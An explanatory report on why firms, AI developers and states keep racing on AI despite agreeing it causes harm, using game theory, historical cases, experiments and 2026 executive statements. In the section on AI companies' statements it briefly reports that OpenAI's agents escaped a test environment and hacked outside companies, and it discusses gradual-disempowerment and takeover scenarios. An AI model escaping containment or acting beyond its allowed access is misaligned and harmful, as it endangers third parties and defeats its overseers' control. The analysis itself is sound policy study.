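# When rivals agree that AI is causing harm but none will slow down first

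## Why seeing a harm may not be enough to stop it

AI-driven erosion is a gradual loss, caused by the spread of AI, of something people value, such as jobs, skills, human oversight or the quality of shared institutions. Firms, AI developers and governments sometimes agree that such a loss is happening but keep using AI in the ways that cause it, because each expects to lose ground to rivals if it slows down alone. Economists and game theorists have long asked whether recognizing a harm is enough to stop it, and AI provides new cases of this problem.

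Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that the bank would probably employ fewer people within five years. Fore (2026), in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people*, reports that he also warned of "civil unrest" if companies rushed into AI layoffs without safeguards. He gave the example of trucking, where a sudden switch to driverless trucks could put some 2 million Americans out of work, and said companies should phase the change in. The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, asked whether he wanted the government to tell JPMorgan that it could not lay people off. Banking Dive reports that he said the bank would agree "if we have to do that to save society".

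The bank was already using AI without waiting for such a law, and Computer Weekly put the number of uses at around 500. Dimon said of the technology that people were "not going to slow it down", as quoted in HCAMag's *'Civil unrest': JPMorgan’s CEO warns of risks with rapid AI rollout*. In February, Fortune (2026) reported him calling again for companies to phase the change in and give society time to adapt. In June, he said that the bank would hire more AI specialists and fewer bankers, according to Steffens Herrera (2026) in *JPMorgan poaches Nomura's international AI strategy chief*.

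Dimon is an imperfect example of a reluctant automator. He objects more to the speed of the change than to its direction, and an executive who says he would accept a law gives up nothing until a legislature passes one. Revell (2026) reports in *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs* that by July he wanted people to stop being "breathless" about job losses, and that he said the bank retrains and redeploys workers rather than cutting headcount. However, an unnamed executive quoted in The Irish Times' *How will history judge today’s chief executives?* (2026) admitted that companies talk of growth but use AI "for productivity and to lose jobs". Burleigh (2026) reports in *Cisco CEO warns workers who worry about change* that Chuck Robbins, who runs the technology company Cisco, has urged leaders not to treat AI as a "cost-reduction efficiency play". This suggests he thinks a company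 can afford not to use it that way.

### What competition does to those who resist

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the pessimistic view, arguing that economies, cultures and states have served human interests tolerably well largely because they depended on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. AI systems that do the same jobs more competitively remove that dependence, and people can then gradually lose influence without any AI system seizing power.

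Competition puts pressure on firms and states to rely on AI. A firm that insists on strict human oversight will be at a disadvantage against one that hands decisions to AI systems, and a state that relies on humans for defence or economic development risks falling behind one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues also expect actors who give way to this pressure eventually to displace those who resist it, whatever the resisters believe. A firm can be right about the harm, refuse to take part, and shrink as its customers go elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who make the same point about states, writing that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

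Collective limits face a similar problem. A rule that requires human oversight or taxes AI revenue gives up some economic value, and the more it gives up, the more a company gains by getting around it. If only some countries adopt the rule, the countries whose people have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. They add that companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on shaping policy and public opinion, so the process may become harder to stop politically as it goes on.

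This argument rests entirely on reasoning about incentives. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure the loss of influence, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. But they do not estimate the competitive penalty, which is what an actor loses by slowing or limiting its use of AI if its rivals do not do the same. The conclusions would be very different if that penalty were one percent of revenue than if it were bankruptcy.

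The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that actors have a selfish interest in keeping control as well as in winning. A few countries and a few companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people direct them. Those people would have to compete so fiercely that they lost their own power, even as truthful AI advisers warned them where they were heading. They deal with one another repeatedly, so each can retaliate later for a breach, which can keep cooperation stable. The loss would also come slowly enough for people to watch it and respond. The post considers scenarios in which all humans lose power even though AI systems reliably act on human intentions, and guesses that these are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe from AI systems that do not act on those intentions.

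The post then argues the other side as strongly as it can, and some of the obstacles it lists are hard to dismiss. There may be twenty leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of officials, owners and senior staff would all have to agree. None of them expects to die of the change, so their personal stake is modest. People also adopt beliefs that excuse what they are already doing. And one country cannot check that another's AI system will keep a promise without inspecting code and training data that the other country will not show. A commenter who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* added that a leader might knowingly accept an AI takeover in a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then. Each leader who accepts makes it harder for the rest to refuse.

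History gives the pessimists some support, though less than they suggest. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet still mostly missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud draws the same lesson from kings who became figureheads. A commenter under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replied that English kings gave up their powers after one had been executed and another had lost his throne, so their power did not just drift away quietly.

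The objection is strongest against the idea that the people who run the leading states and companies would lose everything, and much weaker against ordinary AI-driven erosion. Self-interest restrains an actor only as far as the harm affects that actor, and the post itself accepts that most people might lose influence while a few owners and officials keep theirs. The truckers in Dimon's example do not work for JPMorgan, and a bank that cuts its own staff bears only a small part of any unrest that follows.

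### Two firms and four outcomes

Game theory gives a compact way to see when self-interest protects people and when it does not. A game has players, here two competing firms, and each player chooses an action, here holding back or automating. The payoff is what a player ends up with once both have chosen, on a scale where more is better. Suppose the payoffs are these:

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B automates |
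|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A automates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Firm B holds back, Firm A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by automating. If B automates, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by automating. Automating gives A one point more in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. A choice that is best for a player whatever the others do is called a dominant strategy. The table is symmetrical, so automating is dominant for B as well, and the firms each get 2.

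That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its own choice alone. A firm that switched to holding back would drop from 2 to 1, and this loss is its competitive penalty. If both hold back, each gets 3, but this is not an equilibrium because either firm could get 4 by switching. Game theorists call this game a prisoner's dilemma. Real rivals may be playing a different game, in which restraint can hold once each trusts the other.

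Both firms in this game know the payoffs in the table. Both prefer mutual restraint to mutual automation, and each may know that the other does too. More proof that mutual automation is worse would therefore give them no new reason to act.

The problem is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and so does not enter the actor's own calculation. Whatever the other firm does, a firm that automates adds 1 to its own payoff and takes 2 from its rival's. Each decision to automate leaves the pair 1 point worse off, but the firm making it counts only its own gain. If Firm A owned a share *s* of Firm B, automating would be worth 1 − 2*s* to A, which is negative once A owns more than half of B. The selfish-interest objection is therefore right about any actor that bears that much of the harm it causes.

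These payoffs are assumed, whereas models of competing automators derive them from wages and consumer demand. The French-language article *JPMorgan Chase a révélé que l'IA avait permis à la banque* reports that in July 2026 Dimon told investors not to expect AI to widen profit margins much, because other firms were adopting it as well. This seems to partly fit the box where both automate, in which everyone pays for the technology and nobody pulls far ahead. But it does not show that banks would have done better if they had all held back, which must be true for the game to be a prisoner's dilemma for them. The table also leaves out workers and customers, who may gain or lose in any of the four boxes.

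### Shorter days, large groups and hockey helmets

John Stuart Mill described the same problem with factory hours in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848, Book V, chapter XI). Suppose workers would earn as much, or nearly as much, for nine hours a day as for ten, and generally believed this. Mill argued that the shorter day still would not come about on its own. A worker who insisted on nine hours while others worked ten would either find no employment or lose a tenth of his wages. An informal agreement would probably not last either, because the more workers kept to it, the more each could gain by breaking it. If nearly everyone worked nine hours, a worker who did ten would earn the higher hourly rate and an extra hour's pay. Mill expected so many to do this that the others would have to follow, until even those who started it were working long hours for no more than their old wages.

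Mill concluded that a law limiting hours would let the workers act on their own judgement of their interest, by assuring each of them that the others would do the same. He added that even when everyone agrees that some conduct would benefit them all, following it is not always in each person's interest, and he saw this as the chief reason for having penal laws. He said that he was not recommending a nine-hour law, and that whether shorter hours would lose the trade some of its markets was a question of fact. Dimon's answer in Davos somewhat resembles Mill's argument. The bank would accept a government limit on layoffs, and such a law could also bind its rivals, which is the assurance that Mill's workers lacked.

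The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups will fail to serve their common interest unless something compels their members or gives contributors a private reward. A member who spends its own money or effort on something that benefits the whole group receives only a share of the benefit. In a small group, that share may be large enough to make the effort worthwhile for someone, particularly if one member has far more at stake than the rest. In a large group, the share is much smaller. Suppose restraint costs a firm $1 million and is worth $2 million to its industry. If the industry has a hundred equal firms, the firm that holds back recovers only $20,000. Olson's reasoning supports the selfish-interest objection for a handful of AI developers but undercuts it for the many thousands of ordinary firms deciding whether to replace a clerk.

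Thomas Schelling, also an economist, used ice hockey as his example in a 1973 essay, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. Most professional players did not wear helmets then. They knew the danger, but a player who wore a helmet when others didn't would see a little less and perhaps lose some of his reputation for toughness. Many would have welcomed a league rule requiring everyone to wear one.

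Schelling also asked how many people must hold back together to be better off, even if everyone else carries on. To extend the two-firm example to this question, suppose eleven firms compete, and each one that automates gains 1 and takes 2 in total from the other ten, spread evenly. If all eleven automate, each gets 2. If six hold back together, they also get 2 each, so they gain nothing. If seven hold back, they get 2.2 each, but the four firms outside the agreement get 3.4 each, and any one of the seven could get 3.2 by leaving. A partial agreement can therefore make its members better off while still giving each of them a reason to break it.

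### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that recognized harms will persist rests on four claims:

1. The harm is real, and the rivals share in it.
2. The rivals recognize it.
3. Each rival pays a competitive penalty if it slows down alone.
4. No available coordination device removes that penalty, where a coordination device is a rule, tax, contract, promise or treaty that changes what rivals expect of one another or what it pays them to do.

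If all four hold, rivals who see the harm will go on causing it. Each of the four is open to challenge. On the first, Fore cites a count by the recruiting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of 55,000 jobs lost to automation in 2025. That is small beside JPMorgan's payroll of more than 300,000, but it makes up over three quarters of all AI-related cuts since 2023. Dimon argues that technology has historically created new jobs. Computer Weekly reports that he also agreed with Beddoes that earlier American schemes to help displaced workers had been "incredibly poorly done". New jobs may therefore not spare the people who lose the old ones.

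The second premise fails if one rival sees a harm where another sees progress, in which case evidence and argument could still help settle the disagreement. The third fails if the penalty for slowing down is slight. A firm could then practise unilateral restraint, slowing down without waiting for its rivals. Robbins's advice to other executives seems to assume that many firms can do this.

The evidence against the fourth premise goes back the furthest, because people have built such devices before. The National Hockey League, for example, made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979. But no single body can bind the banks, AI developers and states that compete across borders the way a league can bind its teams.

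## What it means for rivals to agree that something is harmful

When rivals recognize a harm, each may believe privately that it exists, or may also know that the others believe it. The harm may also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Even then, rivals can disagree about its size or what anyone should do about it.

These differences matter because a company deciding whether to slow down has to predict what its rivals will do. The rivals' choices depend on what they expect the company to do.

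### Announcing what everybody already knows

Suppose two AI companies have each discovered that a training method they both use is unsafe. Pausing together to fix it is worth 3 to each company. Carrying on is worth 2 whatever the other does, and pausing alone is worth nothing. A company should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause as well.

At first neither company knows that the other has found the flaw, so both carry on. Then a memo leaks from each company to the other. Each now knows that the other has found the flaw, but company A cannot tell whether its own memo reached company B. If it didn't, B has little reason to expect A to pause and will carry on. If A thinks there is an even chance that B has read the memo, pausing is worth at most 1.5 to A, so A carries on too. B may reason the same way. Both companies then keep using the method, even though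 each knows that the other knows it is unsafe.

Now suppose a researcher announces at a conference that both companies have found the flaw, with both chief executives in the front row. Neither executive learns anything new about the method or about what the other company has discovered, but each now knows that the other heard the announcement and saw them hear it. A no longer has to worry that B thinks A is unaware, so the two can now pause together. They could still both carry on, because a company that expects its rival to carry on does best by doing the same.

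Common knowledge of the harm would change nothing for the two firms in the earlier table, because automating gave each firm one point more whatever its rival did. Common knowledge helps only rivals who would hold back if they were sure the others would too.

### What AI companies' staff and leaders have said

More than a thousand employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026). They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may need a way to gain time, but "intense competitive pressure" discourages companies and countries from slowing down on their own. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop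 the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting them.

The list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total had passed 1,200 a day later, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August. The named signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

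John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, explained his signature much as in the conference example, writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted AI companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Many signatories probably already knew that colleagues elsewhere shared their worry. The list showed them who at rival companies would sign publicly, and let those people know that others had seen their names. The anonymous signatures help less, because a reader learns only that somebody agrees.

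The agreement is also narrower than a reader might infer from the number of signatures. A person could sign and still think the world does not need a slowdown yet, because the signatories are asking for tools that would make one possible. Their comments are personal, and an employee's signature does not commit a company. Some signatories have gone further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards.

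The chief executives began using similar language over the summer. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the essay proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, shared limits among companies in democracies, and cooperation between governments.

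Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreed with Amodei within twenty-four hours. Altman called the proposal for outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). These replies come closer to common knowledge among the companies than the July list did, because the people in charge spoke under their own names and, by replying publicly, showed that they had heard Amodei and wanted him to know it.

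They agreed less about what to do. Altman reportedly supported evaluators and a federal framework of safety standards, while Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

Employers who replace workers have produced nothing as specific. The nearest equivalent is *We Must Act Now*, a short statement of 13 July 2026 by more than 200 economists, AI researchers, technology executives and Nobel laureates. The law firm CMS (2026) reports that the signatories expect a transformation that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, and want governments and businesses to prepare immediately. A firm could agree with all of that and prepare by automating sooner. The chief executives quoted earlier, Jamie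 Dimon of JPMorgan and Chuck Robbins of Cisco, disagree about whether competition forces them to cut staff.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

People can call something harmful without giving anything up, so evidence is more useful when they have backed their views with money. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with more than 1,000 American college students on whether people who use TikTok and Instagram would be better off if the platforms did not exist. Asking how much money someone would accept to give up an account cannot settle this, because that person's friends would still be on the platform.

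The researchers therefore asked for three valuations of a four-week break:

- **Leaving alone.** How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account if the other students kept theirs?
- **Leaving when others have the same offer.** How much would you need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at your university to deactivate for money?
- **Everyone leaving.** Would you choose to have all participating students deactivate, yourself included, and would you need payment for this or be willing to pay for it?

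The researchers designed the payments so that students did best by answering honestly. For the first valuation, a computer generated an offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it if it was higher than the lowest amount they had accepted. Someone who needed only $55 but held out for $80 would miss an offer of $70. For the last valuation, the students learned that one of them, picked at random, might make the choice for all the participants at their university. The researchers would pay the other students whatever they required, so a student who wanted everyone off the platform did not have to feel guilty about imposing that choice on them.

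| Average for current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| Leaving when others have the same offer | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| Everyone leaving | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The same people who wanted $55 to leave TikTok would on average have paid $24 for everyone to leave. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were willing to pay something. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Let *U* be the value of using the platform while others use it, and *N* the value of staying off while others use it, both compared with a world in which nobody does. A person is in the trap when *N* < *U* < 0, meaning that using the platform is worse for them than nobody using it, but being the only one left out is worse still. For TikTok, *U* was −$24 and the cost of leaving alone, *U* − *N*, was $55, so *N* was about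 −$79. The $55 corresponds to the competitive penalty a firm would face for slowing down alone.

People who did not use the platforms disliked them even more. A later paper, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that 83 percent of those who were not on TikTok would pay for a campus-wide break from it. Among users who wanted a platform gone, 40 percent on TikTok and 76 percent on Instagram said they stayed mainly because they feared missing out. The researchers ran the same test on navigation apps such as Google Maps, where one person's use has little effect on people who don't use them. Users valued the existence of those apps, and only 5 percent of respondents preferred a world without them. A general dislike of phones or technology companies therefore cannot explain the result.

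The exact amounts warrant caution. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users were willing to take part in the deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. Participants thought the mass Instagram deactivation had only about a 45 percent chance of happening. When researchers asked TikTok users directly, just 33 percent preferred a world without the platform, although 60 percent had been willing to pay for everyone to take a break. Four weeks off in the summer may appeal to people who would not want to lose the app for good.

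Even so, the experiment shows that heavy use of a product is poor evidence that its users are glad it exists. The students already believed that TikTok was bad for them. But the experiment measured their private beliefs, and each student may have had little idea how many others wanted to leave. The experiment cannot show how many would have left together if they had known.

### Parents who would ban AI but buy it anyway

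The closest measurement for AI concerns homework. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) studied about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The parents named the most they would pay for a $60, three-month premium AI subscription for their child if 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI. Their answers rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in that share, or about $11 from the lowest scenario to the highest, an increase of more than 60 percent.

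The researchers also told some of the parents about a field experiment in which high school students who had used a chatbot for learning did nearly 20 percent worse on quantitative reasoning once they had to work without it. On average, these parents went from expecting AI to improve such skills to expecting it to damage them. Of these parents, 57 percent preferred a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44 percent of those who heard only about AI's benefits. But the warning had almost no effect on what they would pay for their own child's subscription.

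This strongly supports the idea that recognizing a harm may not stop it. The parents learned of a harm, believed it was real, and became more willing to stop everyone from using the AI, but they kept buying it. In follow-up experiments, hearing that other teenagers used the AI did not improve parents' opinion of it, which suggests they were responding to pressure rather than taking other teenagers' use as a recommendation.

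However, the study contains no equivalent of the $24. Parents could favour a ban without paying anything, and a parent who did so might not give up $10 to get one. Their reasons were also mixed. Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* reports that 20 percent of parents who supported a ban but allowed AI mentioned a fear of their children falling behind. More than 70 percent said AI would help in the short run even if it did harm later. Some of that help may matter only as an advantage over classmates, but a parent might also want it if no other child had AI. The risk also depends on the product, since the same field experiment found little or no harm from an AI tutor that guided students without giving them the answers.

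A comparable test for banks would be to ask each one how much it would give up for a rule that stopped all banks, including itself, from replacing staff with AI. Dimon said JPMorgan would accept a limit on layoffs, but he didn't say how much it would give up to get one.

### Those who deny the harm or think it small

Some of the people whose agreement would matter most have not given it. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). This was a particular problem for the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who had asked the US government to support the effort. By early November, Trump had softened from denial to a concern about competition. *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided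 they did not leave the United States far behind China.

Others accept the danger but think it is small or distant. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He thinks it could do billions of dollars of damage through hacking, and that AI companies can reduce the larger risk by monitoring their systems and delaying when a situation looks risky. But those precautions take money and time, which only a company with a lead can spare. If the most careful companies paused now, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He adds that nobody will ever know for certain that AI is safe, so a pause until we are certain would never end. The company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker writes that his views are independent of it.

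Decker and Amodei might agree on most of the possible disasters and still want opposite things this year. Better evidence about how soon AI could become dangerous might bring them closer together, but it would not help two firms that already agree and are each waiting for the other to slow down. So some of what looks like a coordination problem among AI developers is still a disagreement about facts. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an actor's public denial may hide private agreement. Decker suggests that companies may see a warning from people who oppose AI for other reasons as a ploy, like a ceasefire request from an enemy that is losing. He compares this to climate change, which some people denied because conceding anything would have strengthened the case for policies they hated.

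### Whether the companies mean it

Critics suspect AI companies of the reverse, expressing a fear they do not feel. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) describes three versions of this suspicion: the companies may be advertising how powerful their products are, distracting people from present harms, or seeking rules that only large firms can meet. He replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 percent or more. He also points out that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and Amodei did not work in technology.

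This is good evidence that Amodei believes what he says, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic will do, because people within a company disagree. Alexander gives an example from *The New Yorker*. In 2017 Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, proposed that AI labs form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

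In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf says Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also thinks that Anthropic is winning the race and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

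A self-interested company would have reason to call for restraint whatever it planned to do. In the earlier two-firm table, a firm gains two points when its rival holds back, whether or not the firm does the same. A firm that intends to automate would therefore want its rival to believe that both will hold back, and its call for restraint would sound just like a sincere one.

But a company can be sincere about the harm and still not slow down alone. The students who would have paid to be rid of Instagram kept using it, and a company in the same kind of trap would keep training models. A fairer test is whether the company would give something up for a limit that also bound its rivals. Its support for a rule is weak evidence of sincerity if it already complies and its competitors do not. The evidence is stronger if the rule would burden the company at least as much as its competitors, or if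 the company spends money or influence to get the rule passed.

Karpf's own test casts doubt on his judgement of the two men. He does not believe Altman is sincere, yet ABC News reports that OpenAI has put off going public this year while it works on safety, whereas Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares. The delay may have cost OpenAI less than it seems, because AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay and it might have had to sell at a lower price. A company would give more convincing evidence of sincerity if it supported a limit knowing that this would keep it in second place.

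## Which kind of game the rivals are in

A company can sincerely want restraint and still race, and what would stop it depends on the game it is in. The two firms in the first table were in a prisoner's dilemma, so each would automate even if it fully trusted the other to hold back. The two AI companies that had found the same flaw only needed to trust each other to hold back, because they were in an assurance game. In that game, each player prefers to hold back if the others do, and races only for fear that they will not. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare alone.

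Swapping two numbers in the two-firm table makes it an assurance game, and swapping two others makes it a game called chicken. "Racing" here can mean replacing staff, releasing a model early or building weapons.

| What a player gets | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 1 | 1 | 2 |
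| Both race | 2 | 2 | 1 |

### Trust, enforcement and who gives way

In the assurance game, a player whose rival holds back gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by racing. If the rival races, the player gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. If a player thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than one half.

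Players need less trust when they have more to gain from mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 10 instead of 4, holding back would be the better choice once the rival was 12.5 percent likely to do the same. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) apply this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. They argue that a race between the United States and China would risk war, loss of control over the AI, and the collapse of democratic checks in the United States even if it won. Both states should therefore much prefer that neither builds superintelligence, and even inspections that were far from perfect could give each enough confidence to hold back. This conclusion depends on both governments seeing the danger the same way, and Katzke and Futerman think political will is a bigger obstacle than inspection technology.

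Talk can help in an assurance game, because a player who believes its rival's promise to hold back wants to hold back too. But, as with the two firms, a player who intends to race would make the same promise. Players can build trust by letting rivals see what they are doing, or by protecting anyone left holding back alone. Deposit insurance offers such protection. Dasdan (2026) notes in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that depositors have reason to join a bank run when they expect others to withdraw, and that insured depositors no longer gain by joining one.

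In the prisoner's dilemma, the players need enforcement instead. A penalty of 1.5 points for racing would reduce the payoffs from racing to 2.5 and 0.5, below the 3 and 1 from holding back.

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. In this game, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both players. A player who expects its rival to race does better by holding back, getting 2 instead of 1, while a player who expects its rival to hold back does better by racing, getting 4 instead of 3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the rival is *less* than 50 percent likely to hold back. If neither player chooses at random, the only stable outcomes are those in which one races and the other holds back. Two AI developers might be in this position if one reckless company would be dangerous but two would be disastrous.

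Talk can do harm in a game of chicken. A company that convincingly commits itself to racing, perhaps by signing data-centre contracts it cannot cancel, gives its rival a reason to back down. If both companies commit, both race, which is the outcome they most wanted to avoid. They need a way to settle who gives way, or enforcement if both are to hold back. Making mutual racing worse does not remove the temptation to race. If it were worth −10 instead of 1, holding back would be the better choice unless the rival was more than 92 percent likely to hold back too, but a company that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

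### When the same rivals meet again

Firms usually compete for years, so a firm that cheats can lose its rival's cooperation later. Suppose the two firms from the first table play repeatedly. Each holds back until the other automates, then automates in every round after that. If both keep to this, each gets 3 every round. A firm that cheats gets 4 once and 2 from then on, so it gains 1 in the round when it cheats and loses 1 in every later round.

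Let *d* be what a point in the next round is worth today. It is lower if the firm is impatient or doubts there will be a next round. The later losses are worth *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*). This is at least 1 when *d* is at least one half, so restraint can last if the firms value the next round at least half as much as the present one. The threat is believable because a firm whose rival has started automating does best by automating too. But if both firms knew which round was the last, they would both automate in it, since no punishment could follow. They would then have nothing to lose by automating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both would automate from the start.

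Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms automating in every round is also an equilibrium. Suppose *d* is 0.8 and each firm chooses between always automating and conditional restraint, which means holding back until its rival automates. Averaged over time, with later rounds counting for less, the firms get 3 each if both choose conditional restraint and 2 each if both always automate. If they choose differently, the firm that always automates gets 2.4 and the other gets 1.8. This is an assurance game, in which conditional restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 25 percent likely to choose it too. Patient firms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can therefore benefit from talk and trust.

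They also need to notice cheating quickly. Suppose a firm can automate for three rounds before its rival finds out. The cheater gains 1 in each of those rounds, worth 1 + *d* + *d*², and then loses 1 in every later round, worth *d*³/(1 − *d*). The losses are at least as large as the gains only if *d*³ is at least one half, so *d* must be at least about 0.79. More generally, if detection takes *k* rounds, *d*ᵏ must be at least one half.

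The more an agreement's members value the future, the longer the delay in detecting cheating can therefore be before the agreement fails. A developer that values next year at 90 percent of this year would keep to the agreement even if cheating took six years to come to light. One that values next year at 60 percent, perhaps because it thinks somebody may win the race by then, would cheat if it could hide the cheating for two years.

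The rivals might also never notice a breach. Dasdan proves a general condition for an agreement to hold when each breach has some chance of raising an alarm. With the payoffs used here, *d* must be at least two-thirds if a single round of cheating has a 50 percent chance of being caught, and at least 0.8 if the chance is 25 percent. The proof assumes that there are no false alarms. If an innocent firm had a 5 percent chance of triggering one each round, an agreement that ended at the first alarm would last twenty rounds on average.

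Punishment also works less well when cheating gives a firm a lead that its rival cannot take back. Suppose one round of automating leaves the cheater with 2.5 a round after its rival retaliates, instead of 2. Then *d* has to be at least two-thirds to deter cheating. If the lead is worth 3 or more a round, retaliation never leaves the cheater worse off than cooperating would have, so no amount of patience will stop it. A bank can replace the clerks it dismissed, although it may have lost their experience, but an AI developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, once it has published them. A rival that has gone bankrupt cannot retaliate at all. Dasdan expects the incentive to race to be strongest when falling behind would be permanent, but he also cites the early 2025 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that a lead in AI may not last.

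### An AI race with human players

People do not necessarily follow these calculations. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a study completed by 340 online participants, who were paired and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount. Both players got 1 if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so nobody could plan for a known last round.

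The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. But a winner, unlike a loser, might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner who had played Unsafe half the time in the 60 percent group therefore had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

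The kind of game depends on the maximum risk. The table shows the average earnings, calculated from the researchers' formulas, if each player always makes the same choice. It also shows the share of people's choices that were Unsafe from the second round onward.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
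| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe choices by people | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

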